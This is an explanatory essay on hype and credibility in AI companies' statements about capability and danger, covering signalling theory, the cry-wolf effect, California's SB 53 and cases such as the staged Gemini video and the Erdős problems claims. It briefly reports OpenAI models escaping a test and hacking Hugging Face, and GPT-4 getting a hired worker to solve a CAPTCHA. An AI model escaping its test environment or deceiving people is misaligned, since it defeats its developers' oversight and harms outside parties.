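# Hype and credibility in AI company communications: do exaggerated claims weaken trust in safety warnings?

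## What counts as hype, and what AI companies say about danger

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that their systems can do more than any before them, but also that such systems could do great harm. Critics call much of this talk marketing, and some fear that years of exaggeration will lead the public to ignore a warning it should take seriously.

Anthropic's launch of its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the pattern. The company called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" (standard tests), as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. In the same announcement, it warned that without safeguards people could misuse the model's skills, for instance in cybersecurity, to do serious harm.

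Few other industries talk this way about their products. A BBC article, retold in Ratopati's *AI Companies Accused of Profiting from Fear of Technology*, observed that McDonald's would never announce a burger so delicious that it would be unethical to serve. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appeared in the prospectus it had to publish before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), no other company in modern history had gone to such extremes in a prospectus. The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the prospectus of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its content is more unusual than its length, since much of the section concerns ordinary matters such as computing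 contracts, and the risk section of another technology company, Quantinuum, reached 50,400 words.

Companies in other industries also disclose hazards. Drug advertisements, for example, list side effects because regulators require it. But people don't buy drugs for their side effects, while the hazard and the selling point of an AI model are often the same ability. A model that finds software flaws for an owner who wants to fix them can also find them for a thief. An honest description of that ability both promotes the product and warns about it, so readers can infer little about the company's motive from the description alone.

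### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Hype* is a public claim that overstates what a technology can do, or how soon, relative to the evidence available when someone makes the claim. A company would be hyping its chatbot if it announced that the chatbot diagnoses illness as well as a doctor after testing it on only twenty textbook cases. A failed forecast is not automatically hype. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, a prediction that the freelance writer Jones (2026) holds against the industry in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Gates was wrong, but whether he was hyping depends on the evidence he had in 2004. A claim can also be hype even if it later comes true, as when a company announces an ability that its product lacks and the next version has it.

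Hype usually takes the form of a *capability claim*, a statement about what an AI system can do now or will soon do. A *danger warning* is a company's statement that its own or similar systems could cause serious harm. Most danger warnings imply a capability claim, because a weak system could not cause the harm, so a warning can itself be hype. The broader term *safety statement* includes warnings, promises, test results and assurances that a product is safe.

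*Criti-hype* is criticism or alarm that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. The word comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, whose 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* prompted Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Vinsel complained that critics accept the boosters' picture of a world-changing technology, replace the promised paradise with a nightmare, and so end up promoting the technology, while duller and more real problems go unexamined. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitches investors a technology with an uncanny power to make people buy things, and a critic who warns the public about Meta's mind control endorses that pitch.

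The term's meaning has since shifted. Jones uses it for companies' own "hyperbolic self-criticism", which is closer to what others call *fear-based marketing*, the alleged use of danger warnings to make a product seem powerful and its maker responsible. Critics have accused OpenAI of this over its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic over Claude Mythos, a model it at first gave only to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

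Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the danger is inflated. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay and defined criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". That definition covers only imagined dangers, so a reader who thinks the dangers are real won't think the term applies. Calling a warning fear-based marketing also assumes a motive, which is why "alleged" belongs in the definition.

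Two further terms end in "washing", on the model of greenwashing. *Safety-washing* means presenting a company as more careful about safety than its conduct supports, as a firm would if it advertised an outside safety review after allowing the reviewers two days. *AI washing* means overstating how much AI a product uses, or what that AI does, in order to attract customers or investors. Critics accused Coca-Cola of it in 2023, when the company sold a flavour "co-created with human and artificial intelligence" and offered little proof of what the AI had contributed. (Since 2026 some writers also apply the term to employers who blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, which is a separate matter.)

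### The companies and their critics

Four companies make most of the public claims about AI and its dangers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It opposed SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls itself an "AI safety and research company" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta became known for letting anyone download its Llama models for free, and for LeCun's public scorn for warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

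Critics distrust the companies' talk of danger for different reasons. Some deny that the systems are as powerful as the companies say. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour. Others think AI is very useful and the alarm needless. The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks the laboratories to stop what he calls "doom trolling" and behave like ordinary makers of consumer products. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes a similar view and adds that raising the alarm wins people attention and lets them pose as saviours.

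Other critics think the danger is real but still distrust the companies. They include Jones, who wrote for the British campaign Pull The Plug, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's criticism of Anthropic is nearly the opposite of Bender's, although both could be described as "critics of AI companies".

### Kinds of statement, and what the law attaches to them

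A company speaks about danger in several settings, and a false statement costs it far more in some than in others.

The law constrains AI companies' claims least in product launches and interviews. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nobody can sue him for getting that estimate wrong. Executives can forecast just as freely in essays, such as Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes the good that AI might do. Launch announcements carry somewhat more legal risk, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims about a product. But courts allow puffery, the vague praise that no sensible buyer relies on, so it is harder to sue a company for saying "our most capable model yet" than for making up a test score.

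Test reports look more like science, but they can leave out important details. AI companies usually publish them as *system cards*, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) likens to product labels that describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 contains the much-repeated story of the model getting a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, but omits the prompts and interventions of the humans who ran the test. Quanta Magazine also objects that the cards look like compulsory disclosures although companies publish them voluntarily, and suggests that they work as advertising.

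That objection held for GPT-4's card, but the law has since changed. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). They can do this in a system card. SB 53 also requires these developers to write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, which sets out a company's rules for testing its models and holding them back when they reach stated danger thresholds. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

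SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The ban isn't limited to any medium, so it applies to interviews as well as reports, and on its face it covers overstating a danger as well as hiding one. It doesn't cover boasts unrelated to catastrophic risk, and it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general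 can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is small relative to these companies' revenues.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that if a company can be penalized for a wrong statement about catastrophe, its safest course is to say nothing. The law's good-faith exception partly addresses this problem, and a large company cannot stay silent in its test reports, though it can in interviews and essays.

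Companies face the heaviest liability for what they say in securities filings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. If they sue the company itself, they need not prove that it intended to deceive. The law also limits what a company may say while a sale is pending. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft filing, it gave no price or number of shares and said the notice was not an offer to sell.

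Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that the company and its lawyers thought the danger it describes too serious to omit, but poor evidence of how likely they thought it. Leaving a danger out can bring a lawsuit, while including a remote one has little downside and helps the company later, because a shareholder who was free to read the warning cannot easily claim that the company hid the risk. Lawyers therefore list whatever might happen. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied this practice before the filing appeared, with a mock risk factor offering "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring down civilisation.

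### One sentence, several audiences

The Fable 5 warning reached several audiences at once, and each could read it differently. A customer could conclude that the tool is strong and the supplier has taken precautions. Investors could see a lead over rivals, and perhaps a reputation worth paying for. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety "central to its brand". A young researcher worried about catastrophe could see an employer who shares the worry, while the public may simply be frightened. Officials may see a reason to regulate and a company willing to help, or they may suspect *regulatory capture*, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies they govern, for instance by burdening smaller rivals.

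In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. "Alignment" suggests to the public a moral harmony between machines and people, while engineers often mean that a model scores well on some measurable stand-in for human preferences. A company can benefit from the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one when someone objects. LaCroix and colleagues argue that the ambiguity can benefit a company even when every speaker is sincere, because institutions reward it, so "strategic" does not imply a plot. They analysed how the words are used and did not measure how audiences understand them.

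They also discuss insinuation, where a speaker states something harmless openly and leaves the listener to infer a riskier message. Danger warnings fit this description better than they fit double meanings. "People could misuse this model to attack computer networks" is clear and literally describes a hazard, but listeners can also infer that the model is extraordinarily good with computer networks. If accused of boasting, the company can point out that it only issued a caution.

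### Sincere, accurate, believed, trusted

People arguing about these warnings tend to treat four questions as one: whether the speaker means the warning, whether it is true, whether people believe it, and whether they trust the company that gave it. Belief depends on *credibility*, which is how likely a listener thinks it is that a particular statement from a particular source is true. *Trust* is broader, a willingness to rely on a company's competence, honesty and good intentions.

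A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose an electrician who wants work tells a homeowner, correctly, that her wiring will start a fire. In another case, a neighbour with nothing to sell sincerely gives the same warning but is wrong, because the smoke he smelled came from a barbecue. The homeowner may think the electrician is dishonest and still believe his warning, because she has seen scorch marks on the wall. But if he has raised false alarms in the street before, she may not bother to look. This is the *cry-wolf effect*, a fall in belief or response after earlier warnings proved false.

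The same distinctions apply to the AI cases. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, though he called the risk from current models low. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported the remark while the company was preparing to sell its shares. Hubinger may well be sincere, but that doesn't make his figure right. It also doesn't show what Anthropic as a company means by its warnings, since many people with different motives write a company's statements. People can easily say things they don't mean, so observers look for a *costly signal*, an act that supports a statement because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it, such as holding back a product that would have sold.

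Jones, by contrast, distrusts the companies and dismisses their percentages, but still writes that "the existential threat is very real", referring to rogue AI and biological weapons.

Investors' views of the warnings are harder to determine. Anthropic's prospectus warned them of existential risk, and in November 2026 they bought a record $81.3 billion of its shares, which opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They may have taken the warning for legal boilerplate, believed it but thought the odds small, or believed it but reckoned that their own money would make no difference, and the purchase doesn't show which.

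## What theories of communication predict

The investors who read Anthropic's prospectus could not check its warnings themselves, and neither can most other people. The company has the model and the test results, and it gains or loses by what outsiders believe about them. Economists treat this as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act without knowing it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, states that people cannot credibly reveal private information when others can see that they have a motive to misstate it. Economists and psychologists have worked out several partial solutions to this problem.

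### Words that cost nothing

*Cheap talk* is a message that costs nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. It can still be informative. A driver brakes when a passenger shouts that a lorry is coming, because both want to avoid a crash. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes two extremes. The sender can reveal everything and be believed if both sides want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Economists call talk in the second case babbling.

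The interests of an AI company and the public only partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender in this position reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

In a standard numerical example, danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the public wants precautions that match the true level. The company wants precautions 0.1 higher than that, perhaps because alarm makes its product look powerful. If the public believed the danger levels the company reported, the company would add 0.1 to each. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would then add more, and the reports would soon be useless.

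The public could still believe two words, however: "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. It would respond to each word with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between these, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 it does better with "low" and above 0.3 with "high", so it uses both words honestly. If it wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the actual danger, the public would ignore even these two words.

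The public in this model knows about the bias and allows for it, so it is not fooled, but it loses information because a system at 0.95 gets the same word, and the same response, as one at 0.35. If the model is a fair guide, a company known to lean towards alarm won't cause panic, but it also won't be able to tell the public when a case is extreme. Real audiences know less than the public in the model, since they don't know the size of an AI company's bias or even its direction. A company may want more alarm to look powerful, or less to avoid regulation.

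*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which senders can lie without penalty, to verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. Interviews are close to cheap talk, and securities filings are somewhat closer to verifiable disclosure. But securities law mainly punishes omissions, so it does little to make a dire risk factor more believable.

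### Paying to be believed

*Signaling Games* (2007) compares a doctor's diplomas with a celebrity's endorsement and a friend's message. Patients can rely on the diplomas because a doctor who forged them would face heavy penalties. The manufacturer pays for the endorsement, and the celebrity may lose some reputation if the product is bad, so buyers can learn a little from it. The friend gives up almost nothing by leaving a message.

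The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can convey information when it is harder for some people than for others, using education as his example. Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, lecture slides that share their title with Sobel and Crawford's paper, reduces Spence's model to a few numbers. One worker produces 3 units and another produces 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A course of study teaches neither of them anything useful, but it takes 1 unit of effort for the able worker and 3 for the weaker worker. Suppose employers pay graduates 3 and everyone else 1. The able worker gains by studying, since the wage of 3 minus 1 unit of effort leaves 2, compared with 1 without the diploma. The weaker worker would be left with nothing, and so does not study. Employers can therefore trust the diploma, because the course takes more effort for the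 weaker worker. If it took each of them 1 unit, both would study and employers would learn nothing from the diploma.

The same test applies to a company that says its model is too dangerous to sell and holds it back. Waiting loses revenue whether or not the company believes its warning, but a company that doesn't believe it has less reason to wait because it expects no disaster to avoid. The delay is good evidence of sincerity only if waiting is a real sacrifice. If the company lacks the computing power to serve customers anyway, or gets publicity worth more than the lost sales, it would lose little by waiting even if it saw no danger.

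CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defined costly signals more broadly than Spence's model does, as statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it backed down or failed to deliver. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Sunk costs come at the start, as when a company invests in testing facilities. Installment costs come later and recur, as with continuing outside verification, and CSET put Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model in this class. Reducible costs come at the start but can be recovered over time, as when a company invests in making its models easier to interpret.

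These signals are not equally good evidence that a company is worried. A promise constrains a company only if someone notices when the company breaks it and penalizes the company, and a safety framework that the company can rewrite is a weak constraint. Research into interpretable models may recover its cost through better products, so a company might fund it without any fear of catastrophe. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal's meaning can drift once companies have an incentive to copy it. If journalists come to treat withholding a model as a sign that it is powerful, companies can withhold models to get attention.

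### Admissions and advertisements

Most people consider whether a statement hurts the person who made it, without calculating how much. The psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this in 1966, and Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed an explanation for such results in 1978. They argued that listeners try to work out why a speaker takes a position. If he says what they expect from his interests or background, those explain the statement, and listeners learn little about the world from it. If he says the opposite, they need another explanation, and the obvious one is that the evidence convinced him.

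The most dramatic AI warnings are only partly this kind of admission, because the danger they describe is also a strength of the product. A carmaker that announced faulty brakes would be admitting a defect. It would lose sales, and people would believe it partly for that reason. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public. Internal documents described the model as the company's most capable yet, and Anthropic judged its hacking skills too advanced for broad release. It wanted defenders to prepare before others built something similar. Anthropic was admitting that it had a product it couldn't responsibly sell, but it was also advertising its skill and caution.

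On Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's account, a listener who notices that a warning also advertises the product can attribute it to the speaker's interests, whether or not it is true. The warning may still be true, but it loses the extra credibility of an admission. A company keeps more of this credibility when it says that its chatbot invents court cases or that a safeguard failed in testing, because such statements make the product look worse and bring the company little in return. Listeners who reason this way should give more weight to companies' reports that their models are unreliable than to their reports that the models are too powerful.

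### False alarms

False alarms can also weaken belief in later warnings. According to *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie's 2013 doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued in 1984 that belief in an alarm depends on the ratio of recent true alarms to recent false ones. Breznitz opened his book with Alexander the Great, who used this effect against his opponent Porus by marching his cavalry noisily up and down until Porus stopped reacting. The loss of belief can be partial. A resident of Carnation, a town where the emergency siren had sounded falsely many times, told Nautilus that she would still feel a rush of panic at the sound but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

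Mackie points out that the fable behind the term "cry-wolf effect" has two versions. In the familiar one, the boy lies for fun. In the other, he really sees a wolf each time, but the noise of the villagers running to help scares it off before they arrive. They find no wolf, so they conclude that there never was one, just as they would if he had lied, and eventually they stop coming.

Researchers disagree about how strong the cry-wolf effect is in practice. Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, notes that the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman first thought it weak but three years later, writing about flu pandemics, thought it a huge problem. Her thesis suggests that the effect's strength may depend on the hazard. People are warned about a cyclone days before it arrives, but they hear warnings about bushfires for years before a major one, if one comes at all. Warnings about AI catastrophe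 are more like those about bushfires. People may also stop listening because they distrust whoever is warning them, however accurate earlier warnings were. When some New Zealand councils declared local emergencies, one mayor refused, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) described the general problem as "institutional trust fatigue" rather than tiredness with warnings.

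A warning about a risk can be right even if the harm never comes. Mackie's later briefing note, *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), compares such a warning to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house hasn't burned down. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, describes a boy who calls out whenever he thinks there is a one in twenty chance of a wolf. There is a 60% chance that ten such calls in a row will pass without a wolf, so that outcome is only weak evidence against him. Only speakers who state the odds beforehand can use this defence, and it can weaken as the record grows. After two hundred calls and no wolf, the villagers could reasonably conclude that 5% was too high.

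### A worked example

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and learns about them from what the speaker does. A similar but simpler example, with invented numbers, combines the cry-wolf effect with doubts about motive.

Suppose people think that 20% of new AI systems are dangerous. A candid firm issues warnings for 90% of its dangerous systems and, by mistake, for 10% of its safe ones. A promotional firm issues warnings for 90% of its systems, dangerous or not. People cannot tell which kind of firm they are hearing from and think the two are equally likely.

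Now imagine 1,000 systems, half from each kind of firm. Of the 200 dangerous systems, the firms warn about 180. Of the 800 safe ones, candid firms made 400 and warn about 40, while promotional firms made the other 400 and warn about 360. That makes 580 warnings, of which 180 are true, so a warning raises the public's belief in the danger from 20% to 31%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

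P(dangerous, given a warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

The 0.5 is the average rate at which the two kinds of firm warn about safe systems. If the public were sure the firm was candid, it would replace 0.5 with 0.1 and belief would rise to 69%. If the public were sure the firm was promotional, it would use 0.9 and belief would stay at 20%.

If a firm warns about a system and everyone later learns that it was safe, the odds are 9 to 1 that the firm is promotional, because promotional firms issued 360 of the 400 false alarms. The firm's next warning raises the estimated probability of danger only to 22%. After a second known false alarm, the odds are 81 to 1, and further warnings barely change the estimate.

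In this example, a warning hurts the firm's reputation before anyone knows whether it is true, because promotional firms issue 450 of the 580 warnings. Hearing one raises the chance that the firm is promotional from 50% to 78%, so people can become more convinced of the danger and trust the company less at once. A warning that proves correct does not repair the damage, because both kinds of firm warn about dangerous systems equally often and differ in that the candid firm keeps quiet about safe ones. If a firm with 9-to-1 odds of being promotional releases a system without a warning and the system proves safe, the odds return to even.

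Proof that a company means what it says doesn't make its warnings informative. A firm full of sincere people who see danger in almost everything would issue the same warnings as a firm that uses them for promotion, and the public would learn as little from them.

The example leaves out harm that people avert by heeding the warning, as the villagers did in the older fable. If software makers repair the flaws that a new model can find, the attacks never happen and the warning looks false. If people avert half of the harms that firms correctly warn about, each kind of firm has 45 more apparent false alarms, and the odds after one should be a little under 5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A public that ignores averted harm will punish candid firms too harshly. Explaining apparent false alarms helps, because according to *False Alarms and Near Misses*, people who understand why a false alarm happened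 usually respond to the next warning as readily as before.

The calculation also leaves out evidence from anyone but the firm. Suppose a warning has raised belief that a system is dangerous to 22%, and an outside tester, who is right nine times in ten about both dangerous and safe systems, agrees with it. Belief then rises to 71%, even though the firm's reputation has not improved. The tester must be independent, because one who only repeats the firm's results adds no new evidence.

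A good record offers less protection than the example implies, because firms can plan ahead. In Sobel's theory, a speaker sometimes benefits from building a reputation with accurate information and then exploiting it. A candid firm may also keep quiet about a real danger if it fears that one more warning will make it look promotional. Belief is only part of the decision to act on a warning, since most people would get out of bed for a 22% chance that the house is on fire.

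### How doubts about ability spread to warnings

Exaggerated claims about what AI can do may weaken a warning that nobody has tested. A company's warning that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon depends on the model having the necessary skill. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that it does, and thinks that if so, the chance of serious harm is 50%. She puts the risk at 40%. Then several of the company's claims about other scientific skills turn out to be exaggerated, and her confidence in this one drops to 40%. Her estimate of the risk falls to 20%, although she has learned nothing new about weapons.

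If a company's failed boasts convince a listener that it exaggerates in general, she may discount its warnings even on subjects where it never boasted. If she blames the whole industry, a more careful rival will lose credibility too. But her doubts about the company's products should make some warnings more credible. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is dangerous because it is bad at its job, so evidence that its maker overstated its medical skill makes that danger easier to believe. Experiments could test whether real audiences draw these distinctions.

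These predictions assume that people can tell when a boast is false. The kind of double meaning that LaCroix and colleagues call *glosslighting* can prevent that. For example, a company can announce that its model "reasons". If a critic shows that the model fails at simple logic, the company can retreat to the claim that "reasoning" only meant writing out intermediate text before an answer, which no test of logic would disprove.

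### Promises too distant to fail

A claim can also escape testing because it concerns the distant future. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this is why talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has kept its appeal. AGI broadly means a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Hype about an ordinary product ends when the product disappoints, but *deep hype* consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so attention and investment can continue for years.

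Belsunces Gonçalves argues that several kinds of uncertainty sustain deep hype. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money, so each investor can fill the gaps with their own hopes. He thinks deep hype exaggerates dangers as well as benefits. In his view, talk of extinction makes the technology seem inevitable and lets executives pose as ethical guardians of the future, while more immediate problems such as bias and lost jobs get less attention.

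If deep hype depends on an undefined future, the companies' leaders should avoid dates. But Belsunces Gonçalves himself lists several forecasts that have them:

| Speaker | Forecast | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind (2011) | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Never by itself, since a 50% forecast allows either result |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI (September 2024) | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Early 2030 if "a few" means two, 2038 if it means five |
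| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (October 2024) | As early as 2026, or much later | Never, since "much later" has no limit |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind (June 2025) | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | End of 2030, if people agree on what counts |

The companies do sometimes commit themselves to a time, but only Hassabis named a year that could clearly prove him wrong, and even he could dispute what it means for AGI to begin. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as at least $100 billion in profits, which anyone with the accounts could check. But that measures commercial success, and a company could reach it without building anything most people would call general intelligence.

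A deeper weakness of the account is that Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as a fiction because it "is not technically feasible", while also reporting that researchers disagree about whether it is. If AGI is feasible, an honest forecaster who didn't know when it would arrive would also give a wide range of dates, so readers can't tell hype from candid uncertainty by vagueness alone. The account also explains little about claims that can soon be checked, such as a test score or a promise about the next model.

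Another reason extinction warnings are hard to test is that a safe outcome may not prove them wrong. Evan Hubinger estimated a risk above 10% within a decade, but he still thought a safe decade was more likely, and if extinction does occur, nobody will be left to credit his warning. A warning with no date can never become a known false alarm, so in the worked example it could never move the odds to 9 to 1. Any cry-wolf effect on belief in AI catastrophe would therefore have to come from narrower warnings that people can check, such as those about cyberattacks, or from boasts about products they have tried.

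## Capability claims compared with later results

People can check a boast about a product more easily than a warning of extinction, because they soon get to use the product. Some of the best-known boasts from AI companies were false when the company made them, and some misled people by leaving out an important fact. Others came true later than the company had forecast, or were true only of a model's best attempts.

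False claims about what a model can do and forecasts that come true late should affect a company's credibility differently. A company that claims an ability its model lacks is misreporting a fact it could have checked. A company that forecasts an ability a year too early has misjudged the timing, and people who stop paying attention may be surprised when the forecast comes true.

### Google's Gemini video

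On December 6, 2023, Google launched Gemini with a video in which a person draws and handles objects while the model comments on them. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* described "a remarkable back-and-forth" in which the AI seemed to respond to speech and video in real time. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, Google recommended the video as the best way to understand Gemini's "underlying amazing capabilities".

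The spoken conversation shown in Google's Gemini video did not take place. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the video's makers had used still frames from the footage and typed their prompts, so the model received no speech or video. In a notice with the video, Google disclosed only that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity".

Google did publish a fuller account the same day in a blog post, which showed how much the typed prompts had helped. In the video, someone silently makes three hand gestures and Gemini recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors. In the blog post, Gemini received pictures of all three gestures together, a question about what the person was doing, and the hint that it was a game.

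Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, defended the video, saying that "all the user prompts and outputs in the video are real" and that Google had made it to inspire developers (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023). Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023). Even if every output was genuine, the video would have misled viewers, because whoever chose the frames and typed the hint did part of the work that the model appeared to do.

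Four months later, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* called the performance "still nowhere close to reality". In the spring of 2025, about a year and a half after the video, Google began offering phone users live spoken conversation about whatever their camera shows. The video was therefore a fairly good forecast, but Google had falsely presented it as a demonstration of what Gemini could already do.

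### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. That October, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that it had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all had been open for decades.

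Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. His site listed them as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. Weil and Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, deleted their posts, and Bubeck complained that people had misunderstood him. The critic Gary Marcus wrote that he knew nobody who believed Bubeck's explanation, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the episode "embarrassing".

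Weil's claim was false when he made it, and a message to Bloom would have exposed it. But Weil wasn't necessarily lying. "Listed as open" is easy to misread as "unsolved", and The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

Some of the criticism was exaggerated too. Olson wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), a Bloomberg column, that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had found papers that the keeper of the list had missed, which is useful to mathematicians, and Weil, not GPT-5, presented the solutions as new.

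A year later OpenAI made a much larger claim about mathematics and supported it far better. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It warned that results without formal proofs, which are written in code that a computer can check step by step, might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Some results had been checked more than others.

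OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) put at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Without that figure, readers could not have distinguished a model that solves most open problems from one that solves a few out of thousands.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. That is 0.4% of the release, but it is not a final error rate, because people need much longer than a day to read so many papers.

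Mathematicians can check the proofs themselves, but they can't rerun the model because they don't have it. They have to take OpenAI's word for how many problems it tried and for its estimate that each result needed about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Weil's claim about GPT-5 is still false, because a different model produced the later results. But those results came within a year of his mistake, so anyone who took it as a sign that AI was far from solving open problems was wrong.

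### The share of code that AI writes

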